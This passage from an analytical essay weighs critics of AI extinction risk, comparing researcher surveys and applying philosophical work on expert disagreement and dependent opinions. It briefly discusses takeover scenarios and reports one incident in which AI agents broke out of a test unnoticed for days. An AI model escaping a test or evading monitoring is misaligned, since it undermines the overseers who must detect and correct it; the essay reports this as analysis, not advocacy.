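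Some recent evidence fits the idea of a bottleneck. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who posed the questions rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor include an account of this work in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases are very few, and the "yet" leaves open the possibility that agents may do such research later.

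Thorstad may be the most independent of these sceptics. He worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Greaves directed, so any social pressure would have pushed him towards fearing AI.

Thorstad's argument supports (a) where the danger is a system suddenly overtaking us. It has less force where the change is slower, because a system that takes thirty years to surpass people may still be impossible to control once it has. A laboratory might also run a million copies of an AI researcher, which could make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Thorstad can fairly reply that a slow change gives people time to respond, though they would still have to use that time.

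### Physical and ecological limits

In the summer of 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues asked in Noema magazine how an AI system would physically kill everybody (*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*). Three of the four are at Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

Some scholars reject extinction risk by arguing from biology. One species wipes out another, they say, by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. AI isn't competing with us for resources, since people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. It would have reason to eliminate people only after mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making all ran without them, and a superintelligence would presumably see that it needed us until then. AI can't hunt us unless governments give it weapons of mass destruction,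 and how much it pollutes is up to us. These scholars conclude that each stage on the way to extinction is a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and act.

They conclude a moderate form of (a), calling extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely but "not an impossibility". They also argue for (c), saying that legislators and researchers have limited attention and that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids for the same reason.

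Richards and his colleagues don't name any of the three critiques' leading authors. They disagree with Bender on a basic point, since they think current models arguably have some understanding of the world, and they complain that many people in AI ethics dismiss technical progress. Their distraction argument was already common by then, so they may have picked it up from others, but the argument from biology seems to be their own.

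The argument has two weak points. It assumes that a dangerous system would want to survive and would plan for it, but a system that helped someone release a lethal pathogen could kill its own caretakers and then stop working when the power failed. Extinction can also be an unintended side effect, as in their own example of the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to destroy three-quarters of all species.

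Checkpoints also help only if somebody watches them. In July 2026 OpenAI failed for days to notice that its agents had broken out of a test.

### What AI researchers told University College London

These sceptics are a few individuals. The best-known recent source on the opinions of AI researchers generally is a survey by the Department of Science and Technology Studies at University College London (UCL), which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They listed 165,226 people who had published papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and invited a random 99,516 of them to take part between June and July 2024. One of the many questions was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

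Only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and jobs at 7.1. Hype was mentioned in 5.1 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues regard the result as a correction to the "AI safety" focus on long-term risks.

A 2023 survey by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, seems to contradict this one. AI Impacts asked researchers for probabilities, and its lead researcher, Katja Grace, defends the method in the organisation's *FAQ*.

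| | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What one thing most worries you about AI? | What is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power? |
| People invited | 99,516 | About 20,000 |
| Responses analysed | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 7.6 per cent counting everyone who started; about 4 per cent counting the responses analysed | 15 per cent |
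| Main result | 3.4 per cent named existential risk | Median of 5 per cent, or 10 per cent in one version of the question |

Both results can be true. A homeowner may say that a leaking roof worries her most and still think a fire likely enough to insure against. The UCL question measures priorities, so it is evidence about (c) and not about (a). Its category for existential risk was also narrow. Another 4.0 per cent of answers concerned keeping AI under human control, and 1.0 per cent concerned people losing power to it. One answer could fall into up to three categories, so these figures may overlap, but together with the existential risk category they come to at most 8.4 per cent. Some of those who named malicious use may also have had engineered pathogens in mind.

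Each survey has faults. The UCL team offered no payment, used only English and got answers from about one in 23 of the people it invited, and it accepts that those who chose to reply are unlikely to be typical. AI Impacts paid its respondents and kept its invitation vague to avoid attracting only worried people. But according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Margaret Mitchell objected that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES. AI Impacts also gets some of its money from effective altruists.

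Grace answers the charge of bias by pointing out that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent. This suggests that enthusiasts didn't inflate the figure, but it also means that many of the estimates are weak evidence, because they came from people who had barely considered the question.

The UCL survey does show that people outside AI ethics are sceptical about making extinction a priority. O'Donovan and colleagues drew the respondents mainly from technical fields, and three-quarters said that their jobs mostly involved AI. The respondents were not complacent about the technology either. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

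The survey didn't ask respondents what they had read or how probable they thought extinction was, so it doesn't show why they held these opinions. A computer-vision researcher may have put extinction low on her list because she sees her own models fail every day, or because she had read "AI Snake Oil". People who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or control (5 per cent against 1 per cent of those who didn't), and less likely to worry about hype (2 per cent against 10). Opinions about where the technology is going therefore seem to be linked to opinions about its risks, but the survey can't show which came first.

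The UCL researchers' interpretation draws partly on other critics, even if the answers don't. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI researchers see AI as "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the language of existential risk grew out of a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology", a claim she could not have drawn from the answers themselves.

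### Scholars who keep part of the risk

Some scholars know the critiques well and still think that AI might ruin humanity's future. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the comparison of FAccT and AIES papers with papers on AI safety, has published in both fields. Her "Two Types of AI Existential Risk", circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, distinguishes *decisive* risk from *accumulative* risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative one builds up from many smaller harms that weaken a society until an otherwise survivable shock brings it down.

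She imagines several of these harms arriving together. People stop trusting the news because of fake videos and automated propaganda, and stop trusting the state because of surveillance and biased decisions. Automation puts many out of work, and hackers find security holes faster than engineers can close them. A society with only one of these problems would probably recover from a large power cut, but one with all of them might not, because people wouldn't believe official instructions, the government would have no money to spare, and rivals might use the confusion to attack.

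If Kasirzadeh is right, claim (c) is much weaker, because work on present harms is also work on existential risk and nobody has to choose between them. Müller and Spielkamp similarly trace a chain from human rights violations to a world that can't cooperate. Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, on enormous future populations or on whether a language model understands anything, so none of the three critiques applies to it directly.

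The difficulty with accumulative risk is explaining why a collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from plague, civil war and the loss of most of their institutions, so Kasirzadeh needs a reason why this collapse would be different. She treats society as a system whose parts affect one another, which makes the story plausible but doesn't show how strong the connections are. Even a permanent collapse of this kind could leave billions of people alive, so a scholar can accept accumulative risk and still reject extinction risk.

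Others accept more of the danger as real. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised exaggerated claims about language models for years, signed the pause letter in 2023. Torres attacked longtermism but also wants a moratorium on AGI.

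## How much shared sources reduce the weight of agreement

Some scholars came to doubt AI extinction risk independently, while others took their doubts from a few well-known texts. A reader who can't judge the arguments herself has to decide how much weight to give the number of scholars who share these doubts. Philosophers have long debated this question. Most agree that someone who blindly copies an opinion adds no weight to it, but they disagree about experts, who usually influence one another but seldom copy blindly.

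### Gurus and rumours

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He thought she could look at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. He was wary of relying on the number who agree.

Suppose a guru has disciples who believe whatever he believes. Each disciple is exactly as reliable as the guru, because they are always right or wrong together. But someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing by hearing it from a disciple, or from a thousand disciples. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if all four heard it from the same place and none of them checked it.

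Goldman expressed this as a ratio of probabilities. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y be the facts that two experts endorse it. The strength of their joint endorsement as evidence is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The bracket containing only X measures how much one expert's endorsement alone shifts the odds on H, and the bracket containing Y measures how much the other expert's endorsement shifts them further. A disciple endorses H with probability 1 whether H is true or false, so his bracket equals 1 and his endorsement leaves the odds unchanged.

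A colleague who goes along with an expert only 80 per cent of the time still adds no weight to the expert's view if he is just as likely to go along when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. A further endorsement counts only if the person is more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false.

A person who agrees with an expert can add evidence if she has some of her own, such as a separate experiment. She can also add evidence by thinking of objections to the expert's reasons that the expert never considered, and finding that none of them works. So a scholar who learnt an argument from Torres or Bender may still add evidence, as long as she would probably have rejected the argument if it had been bad.

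Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on one another. He wouldn't advise a novice to trust creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he assumes that creationists rely more heavily on their leaders.

On one reading of their work, the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar held that scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with other scientists and never reflect nature. Goldman also says that if this were so, no number of agreeing scientists would be evidence of anything. Few people in science and technology studies (STS) hold a view that extreme, but a critic from the field who did could not cite the number of critics as evidence against extinction risk.

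### Following someone for a reason

Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly disagree about how to respond when an equally competent colleague disagrees, but they agree that additional opinions carry less weight when they are not independent. Elga holds that another opinion should move us only to the extent that it is independent of those we have already considered, and calls this "completely uncontroversial". Kelly wrote in 2010 that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese overview of the dispute, quotes his example that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

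Kelly thinks we should weigh other people's opinions along with the arguments, and that enough independent opinions can outweigh almost any argument. A reader who wrongly assumes the opinions are independent will therefore give the arguments too little weight.

David Coady challenged this consensus in *When experts disagree* (2006). He argued that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, that his examples are unconvincing, and that dependent opinions can carry weight. He also gave a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts, drawing on the idea of an *information cascade*, in which people decide one after another and each can see what earlier people chose.

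To see how a cascade works, suppose 100 scholars decide in turn whether to accept a claim. Each has a private hunch that is right 60 per cent of the time, and sees the earlier decisions but not the hunches behind them. If the first two accept the claim, the third should accept it even if her own hunch is against it, because two hunches outweigh one. The same is true of everyone after her. All 100 acceptances then rest on two hunches, and together they multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Each scholar decided reasonably, and an observer with no other evidence should still lean slightly towards the majority.

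Coady's 2012 book *What to Believe Now* adds another reason, which Alexandra (2014) finds persuasive in a review with the same title. People who haven't investigated a question may still be good at telling who has investigated it well, a skill Coady calls *meta-expertise*. Many climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for any particular result, but they know enough to recognise sound work. So if most of them accept one group's findings and reject another's, their choice is evidence for the findings they accept.

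When an AI ethicist trusts Bender rather than Bostrom, the value of her choice depends on whether her training helps her tell which of them is right about the question at hand. Her training may help with questions about language models but not with the ethics of future generations.

Coady also defended rumours, arguing that each person who repeats one has found it plausible. Alexandra objects that people often find a story plausible because it fits what their group already believes, as when anti-Semites in medieval Europe spread false tales of ritual murder by Jews. But Alexandra accepts that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so, because employees care about the truth, someone there usually knows the facts, and people learn whom not to believe.

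Researchers can check each other's claims about present harms. If someone misdescribes a hospital's software, others can examine it and will remember who got it wrong. Opinions about whether AI will kill everyone can't be corrected this way because nobody has the facts yet, so a scholar can repeat a mistaken view for decades without damaging her reputation.

Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence: Why Numbers Matter" (2013). According to Alves and Posselt, she distinguishes beliefs that rest entirely on one source from those that rest on it only partly. Suppose two experts separately read a new book in their field and accept its conclusion. Each used her own knowledge to judge the book, so a layperson who hears from both has more reason to believe the conclusion than if she had heard from only one.

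Lackey argues that people who rely wholly on someone else can still add weight if they do so critically, by asking whether the source is reliable and whether the claim fits what they already know. She accepts that a person who merely parrots another adds nothing, but she thinks this is because the person is irrational and so isn't the other's equal as a judge. She doesn't think we need a special rule against dependent opinions.

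### Could we have predicted the agreement?

In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett (2019) defends a rule for discounting dependent opinions by redefining "dependent". On his account, one person's belief depends completely on another's if knowing the second would have let us predict the first with certainty. In his example of a logic exam, Beth answers five questions in six correctly, so a cheat who sees her answer should be about 83 per cent confident in it. If Chad copies Beth blindly, a cheat who also sees his matching answer should still be about 83 per cent confident.

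If Chad is as good as Beth and works separately, the figure rises to about 96 per cent. They will both be right 25 times in 36 and both wrong once in 36, so when they agree they are right 25 times out of 26. If Chad instead copies Beth's answer and then checks it, with an even chance of correcting any mistake and no chance of spoiling a correct answer, they are right about 91 per cent of the time when they agree. His agreement still adds some evidence, because he might have changed the answer.

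Lackey and Barnett therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that someone who takes a view from another person adds weight to it only if they have assessed it critically. Barnett's test has the advantage of also covering people who have never met. He imagines that millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, and a woman called Dawn judges it by their head movements. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time and nobody ever misapplies one. The millions say that a certain chicken is male, and Dawn says it is female. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions' agreement was predictable even though they didn't copy one another.

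Education can have a similar effect. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most people of his generation who studied philosophy at Oxford accepted a sharp distinction between statements that are true by their meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on how the world is, while most who studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident, since the students had heard the arguments from teachers they admired.

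If we could have predicted from a scholar's training that she would find warnings about AI self-serving, her opinion mostly reflects her education and is weak evidence about the warnings. It would be stronger evidence if she had examined several warnings and judged only some of them self-serving.

Barnett also points out that agreement between linked people is sometimes worth more than agreement between independent ones. If Beth is weak where Chad is strong, they will rarely make the same mistake, so an answer they share is very likely right. The closest example in the AI dispute is agreement across the camps. Gebru and Torres distrust the fear of extinction, and Bengio and his co-authors in *Science* take it seriously, but all of them warn that people may build systems whose safety nobody can test. Because the two camps tend to overlook different things, their agreement is better evidence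 than agreement among the same number of people in either camp.

### The effective number of voices

Barnett's test shows whether agreement adds anything, but not how many independent judgements a large group of critics is equivalent to. Statisticians have a formula for a simplified case. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, and their errors have the same variance, σ², which measures their typical size. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two people's errors. If ρ is 0, one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and if it is 1, everyone makes the same error.

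The average of the *n* estimates has a variance of σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*. The average of *m* fully independent estimates has a variance of σ² / *m*. If we set the two equal and solve for *m*, we get the *effective number of voices*:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

| Number of people | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

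A correlation of 0.05 might be too small to notice between two scholars, but it reduces 100 critics to the equivalent of about 17 independent ones. However large the group, *m* can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05 and 5 when it is 0.2. Once a group is large, adding more people like its members therefore provides little extra evidence.

A critic from outside a group that shares sources adds much more than another member of that group. If the 100 critics form five circles of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 between judgements inside each circle and none between circles, each circle counts as about 1.9 independent judgements and the whole group as about 9.5. A twenty-first member of a circle adds less than a hundredth of an independent judgement, while a critic who belongs to no circle adds a whole one. Thorstad came to doubt an intelligence explosion by a separate route, while working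 among longtermists, so he may add more than dozens of people who share the same reading list.

Nobody has measured ρ for the critics of extinction risk, and co-authorship figures can't replace it. To estimate it, researchers could ask members of both camps to forecast many questions about AI that will be settled within a few years, such as scores on new tests, accidents or numbers of jobs lost, and then check whether people in the same camp tended to err in the same direction. This would be only a rough guide, since scholars may think independently about next year's job figures and still follow one another on extinction.

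The formula also leaves out how good each person's judgement is. Five independent people who understand a subject may deserve more trust than 100 independent people who don't. The figure of 4.8 is therefore a reason not to judge the critics' case by how many people signed, but it doesn't by itself make that case weak.

### Readers who didn't endorse

Goldman's ratio suits critics' judgements better because critics mostly endorse or reject claims instead of estimating quantities. Suppose a well-known critic publishes an argument for a claim, and we have already counted her opinion as evidence. Ten of her readers then endorse the claim. If they would have endorsed it whether it was true or false, the ratio is 1 and their agreement leaves the claim's odds unchanged.

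Now suppose that the readers are slightly discerning, so that each independently endorses the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and ten endorsements multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Each reader is wrong four times in ten, and they all got the argument from the same person, but their agreement is still strong evidence because each might well have said no.

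But suppose that 15 other readers of the same quality read the argument and declined to endorse it. A reader declines with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, so each one who declines divides the odds that it is true by 1.5. Together, the ten endorsements and 15 refusals multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰ / 1.5¹⁵, or about 0.13. Someone who saw only the endorsements would be nearly certain of the claim, although the full set of responses makes it improbable.

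However, some readers who stay silent may agree with the claim. Suppose that half of all readers keep their opinions to themselves, whatever those opinions are. The chance that a reader publicly endorses the claim is then 0.3 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so an endorsement still multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. Silence is only slightly more likely if the claim is false (0.8 against 0.7), so 15 silent readers reduce the odds much less than 15 refusals would.

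| What we learn | Effect on the odds | A person who started at 50 per cent should now be at |
|---|---|---|
| Ten readers endorse, and would have done so regardless | × 1 | 50 per cent |
| Ten slightly discerning readers endorse | × 58 | 98 per cent |
| Ten endorse and 15 decline | × 0.13 | 12 per cent |
| Ten endorse and 15 say nothing, when half of all readers keep quiet | × 7.8 | 89 per cent |

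In these examples, the weight of agreement depends far more on how well readers tell good arguments from bad, and on how many others read the source without being persuaded, than on whether the endorsers encountered the same source. Showing that a hundred critics had all read "Stochastic Parrots" would therefore be little help in weighing their agreement. It would help much more to know how many people read it and remained worried about extinction, and how readily its admirers accept bad arguments for the same conclusion.

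In a case Barnett calls "Moved by Argument", Beth thinks of an argument and Chad finds it convincing. To judge Chad's discernment, and so what his agreement is worth, Barnett suggests asking how likely Chad was to be convinced by a good argument from Beth, and how likely by a bad one. We should ignore that he did agree, but may take into account that Beth is charismatic or that Chad likes to contradict her.

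The best sign of the critics' discernment is that some of them reject weak arguments from their own side. Kristian Lum told her colleagues in AI ethics to stop dismissing language models as snake oil. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who are sceptical of AGI, warn that other sceptics treat its supporters as too alike. Agreement from such people carries more weight. Some scholars showed less discernment when they cited the distraction argument as established after Hoes and Gilardi had published evidence against it.

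Readers who don't reject extinction risk are harder to find. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Gary Marcus have publicly taken some of the danger seriously, but we don't know how many people who signed the FAccT community's statement privately thought it was real. A study that begins with scholars who reject extinction risk will miss them. Researchers would have to start with a random sample of readers, such as people who have cited "Stochastic Parrots" or "The TESCREAL bundle" for any purpose, and ask each of them about all four claims.

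### Borrowed opinions and checked arguments

A scholar's opinion isn't independent if she accepts a claim because a colleague she trusts believes it. If she follows the colleague's reasoning, tries to break it and fails, she has checked the argument, even though she didn't invent it. For example, a statistician who reworks Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of two forecasters and gets the same result has checked part of the case for (b), the claim that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction. The same statistician may believe (a), the claim that extinction is very improbable, only because she heard it from a colleague. Barnett holds that we should assess the independence of opinions rather than people, so a scholar's opinion can be independent on one claim and not on another.

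A reader who can judge the statistician's calculation should rely mostly on it. If the reader treats the calculation as strong evidence and then counts each person it persuaded as further evidence, much of the same evidence is counted twice. Those people's agreement still has some value, since they might have noticed a mistake that the reader missed.

Goldman suggests that a layperson who can't judge two experts' reasoning can still check whether each answers the other's objections. An expert who answers every objection, and whose opponent never answers hers, probably knows more, though a smooth manner can mislead an audience. In the dispute over AI, Thorstad responds in detail to Chalmers and Bostrom, and Narayanan and Kapoor have exchanged long replies with the AI Futures Project. A layperson can't apply this test to a two-line quotation saying there is no evidence of any danger.

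Laypeople can also judge experts by their past record. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anybody can look up on the day and see whether she was right. Some claims about AI can now be checked this way, such as the one behind Bender and Koller's bear question, which anyone with a phone can put to a chatbot. Laypeople can keep a similar record for people who fear extinction, as long as the forecasts come due before the extinction itself.

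### What the numbers are worth for each claim

Claim (a), that extinction by AI is very improbable, is factual, so informed people's opinions can in principle be evidence for it. Judging it well requires understanding what AI systems may become able to do, how weapons or pathogens could spread, and how governments and companies would respond. Nobody is expert in all of these, and nobody has a record of getting this kind of question right. Among the critics, computer scientists such as Narayanan can assess what the systems do, and people who study technology in use know how slowly organisations change. But a linguist or historian who asserts (a) has usually gone beyond her field.

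A long list of critics therefore adds little to the case for (a), but the few who have worked out different reasons add more. Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion, the argument from biology by Richards and his colleagues, and Newport's doubts about the uneven abilities of language models could all be wrong, but for different reasons. That leaves perhaps a handful of critics worth hearing, each with an argument that readers can examine.

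Claim (b) concerns a method of reasoning, so the relevant experts are statisticians, forecasters and philosophers of probability, and most of the critics are none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor are a shared source for this claim, but they have published their whole argument. A reader who can follow it should judge it on its merits rather than by how many people accept it.

A critic who accepts the strict form of claim (b), that nobody has any means of estimating the probability of extinction, can't cite other scholars' agreement as evidence for (a). If (b) is true, experts are no more likely to call the probability tiny when it is tiny than when it is large, so Goldman's ratio is 1 for each of them.

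Claim (c), that extinction deserves less attention than present harms, has several parts. The critics' agreement carries real weight on how much harm AI does now, because they have great expertise on this and audits by different teams with different methods support one another. Ranking present harms above extinction also requires judging how large the danger of extinction is, and the critics have no more authority on that than on claim (a). The idea that talk of extinction distracts people is a claim about public opinion and politics, so survey experiments and parliamentary records are better evidence for it than the number of scholars who agree.

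The ranking also depends on values, such as how to compare a wrong already done to a few people with a risk to everybody. Coady denies that there can be moral experts. Alexandra thinks this goes too far, because a morally sensitive historian who has read about many cultures will know more moral truths than most people do. But he adds that we still hold people responsible for hard moral choices they make on a wiser person's advice. On this part of (c), the number of critics shows what many well-informed people care about. A legislature has good reason to listen to them, much as it listens to voters, but their number doesn't show that a person who ranks the dangers differently is mistaken.

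Respondents to the University College London survey rarely named existential risk as their greatest worry, and their agreement on priorities is too broad for a small circle of critics to have produced.

Agreement among many critics carries the most weight for (d), the claim that talk of extinction serves companies or an ideology, because many of them have spent their careers on this subject. Historians have studied earlier booms, sociologists have studied how promises attract money, and former employees have seen companies from the inside. Their evidence comes from different sources, and readers can check some of it against published grants and investments.

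Shared sources still reduce the weight of agreement somewhat. Gebru's and Mitchell's accounts of Google, for example, come from the same dispute, so they are not two independent findings. The evidence for (d) is also stronger for some speakers, such as chief executives, than for others.

Goldman reports a 1999 study that supports the suspicion behind (d). It found that 38 per cent of published studies of new cancer drugs with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Experts who take money from an interested party tend to produce results that suit it, even when they aren't lying. The comparison is a reason to give a company's testimony about AI less weight, but we can't infer from it whether the danger exists.

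### The same test for people who fear extinction

People who fear extinction share sources too. Many of them started with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible* or Yudkowsky's writing on LessWrong, and Open Philanthropy has paid for much of the research. More than 350 people signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023. If the correlation of their errors were 0.2, they would be equivalent to 4.9 independent voices, compared with 4.8 for 100 critics with the same correlation. Nobody has measured ρ for this group either, and it could be higher or lower than for the critics. The list also leaves out anyone who read the statement and declined to sign, and students who joined the field because they already feared extinction were likely to agree with their colleagues. Funding raises the same doubt as in the cancer studies, since researchers whose grants depend on the danger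 have a reason to find it serious. By Barnett's test, the most informative supporters are the ones whose agreement was hardest to predict, such as Hinton and Bengio, who had resisted the idea for years. But historians and political scientists, including some of the critics, know more than they do about whether governments would stop a dangerous system in time.
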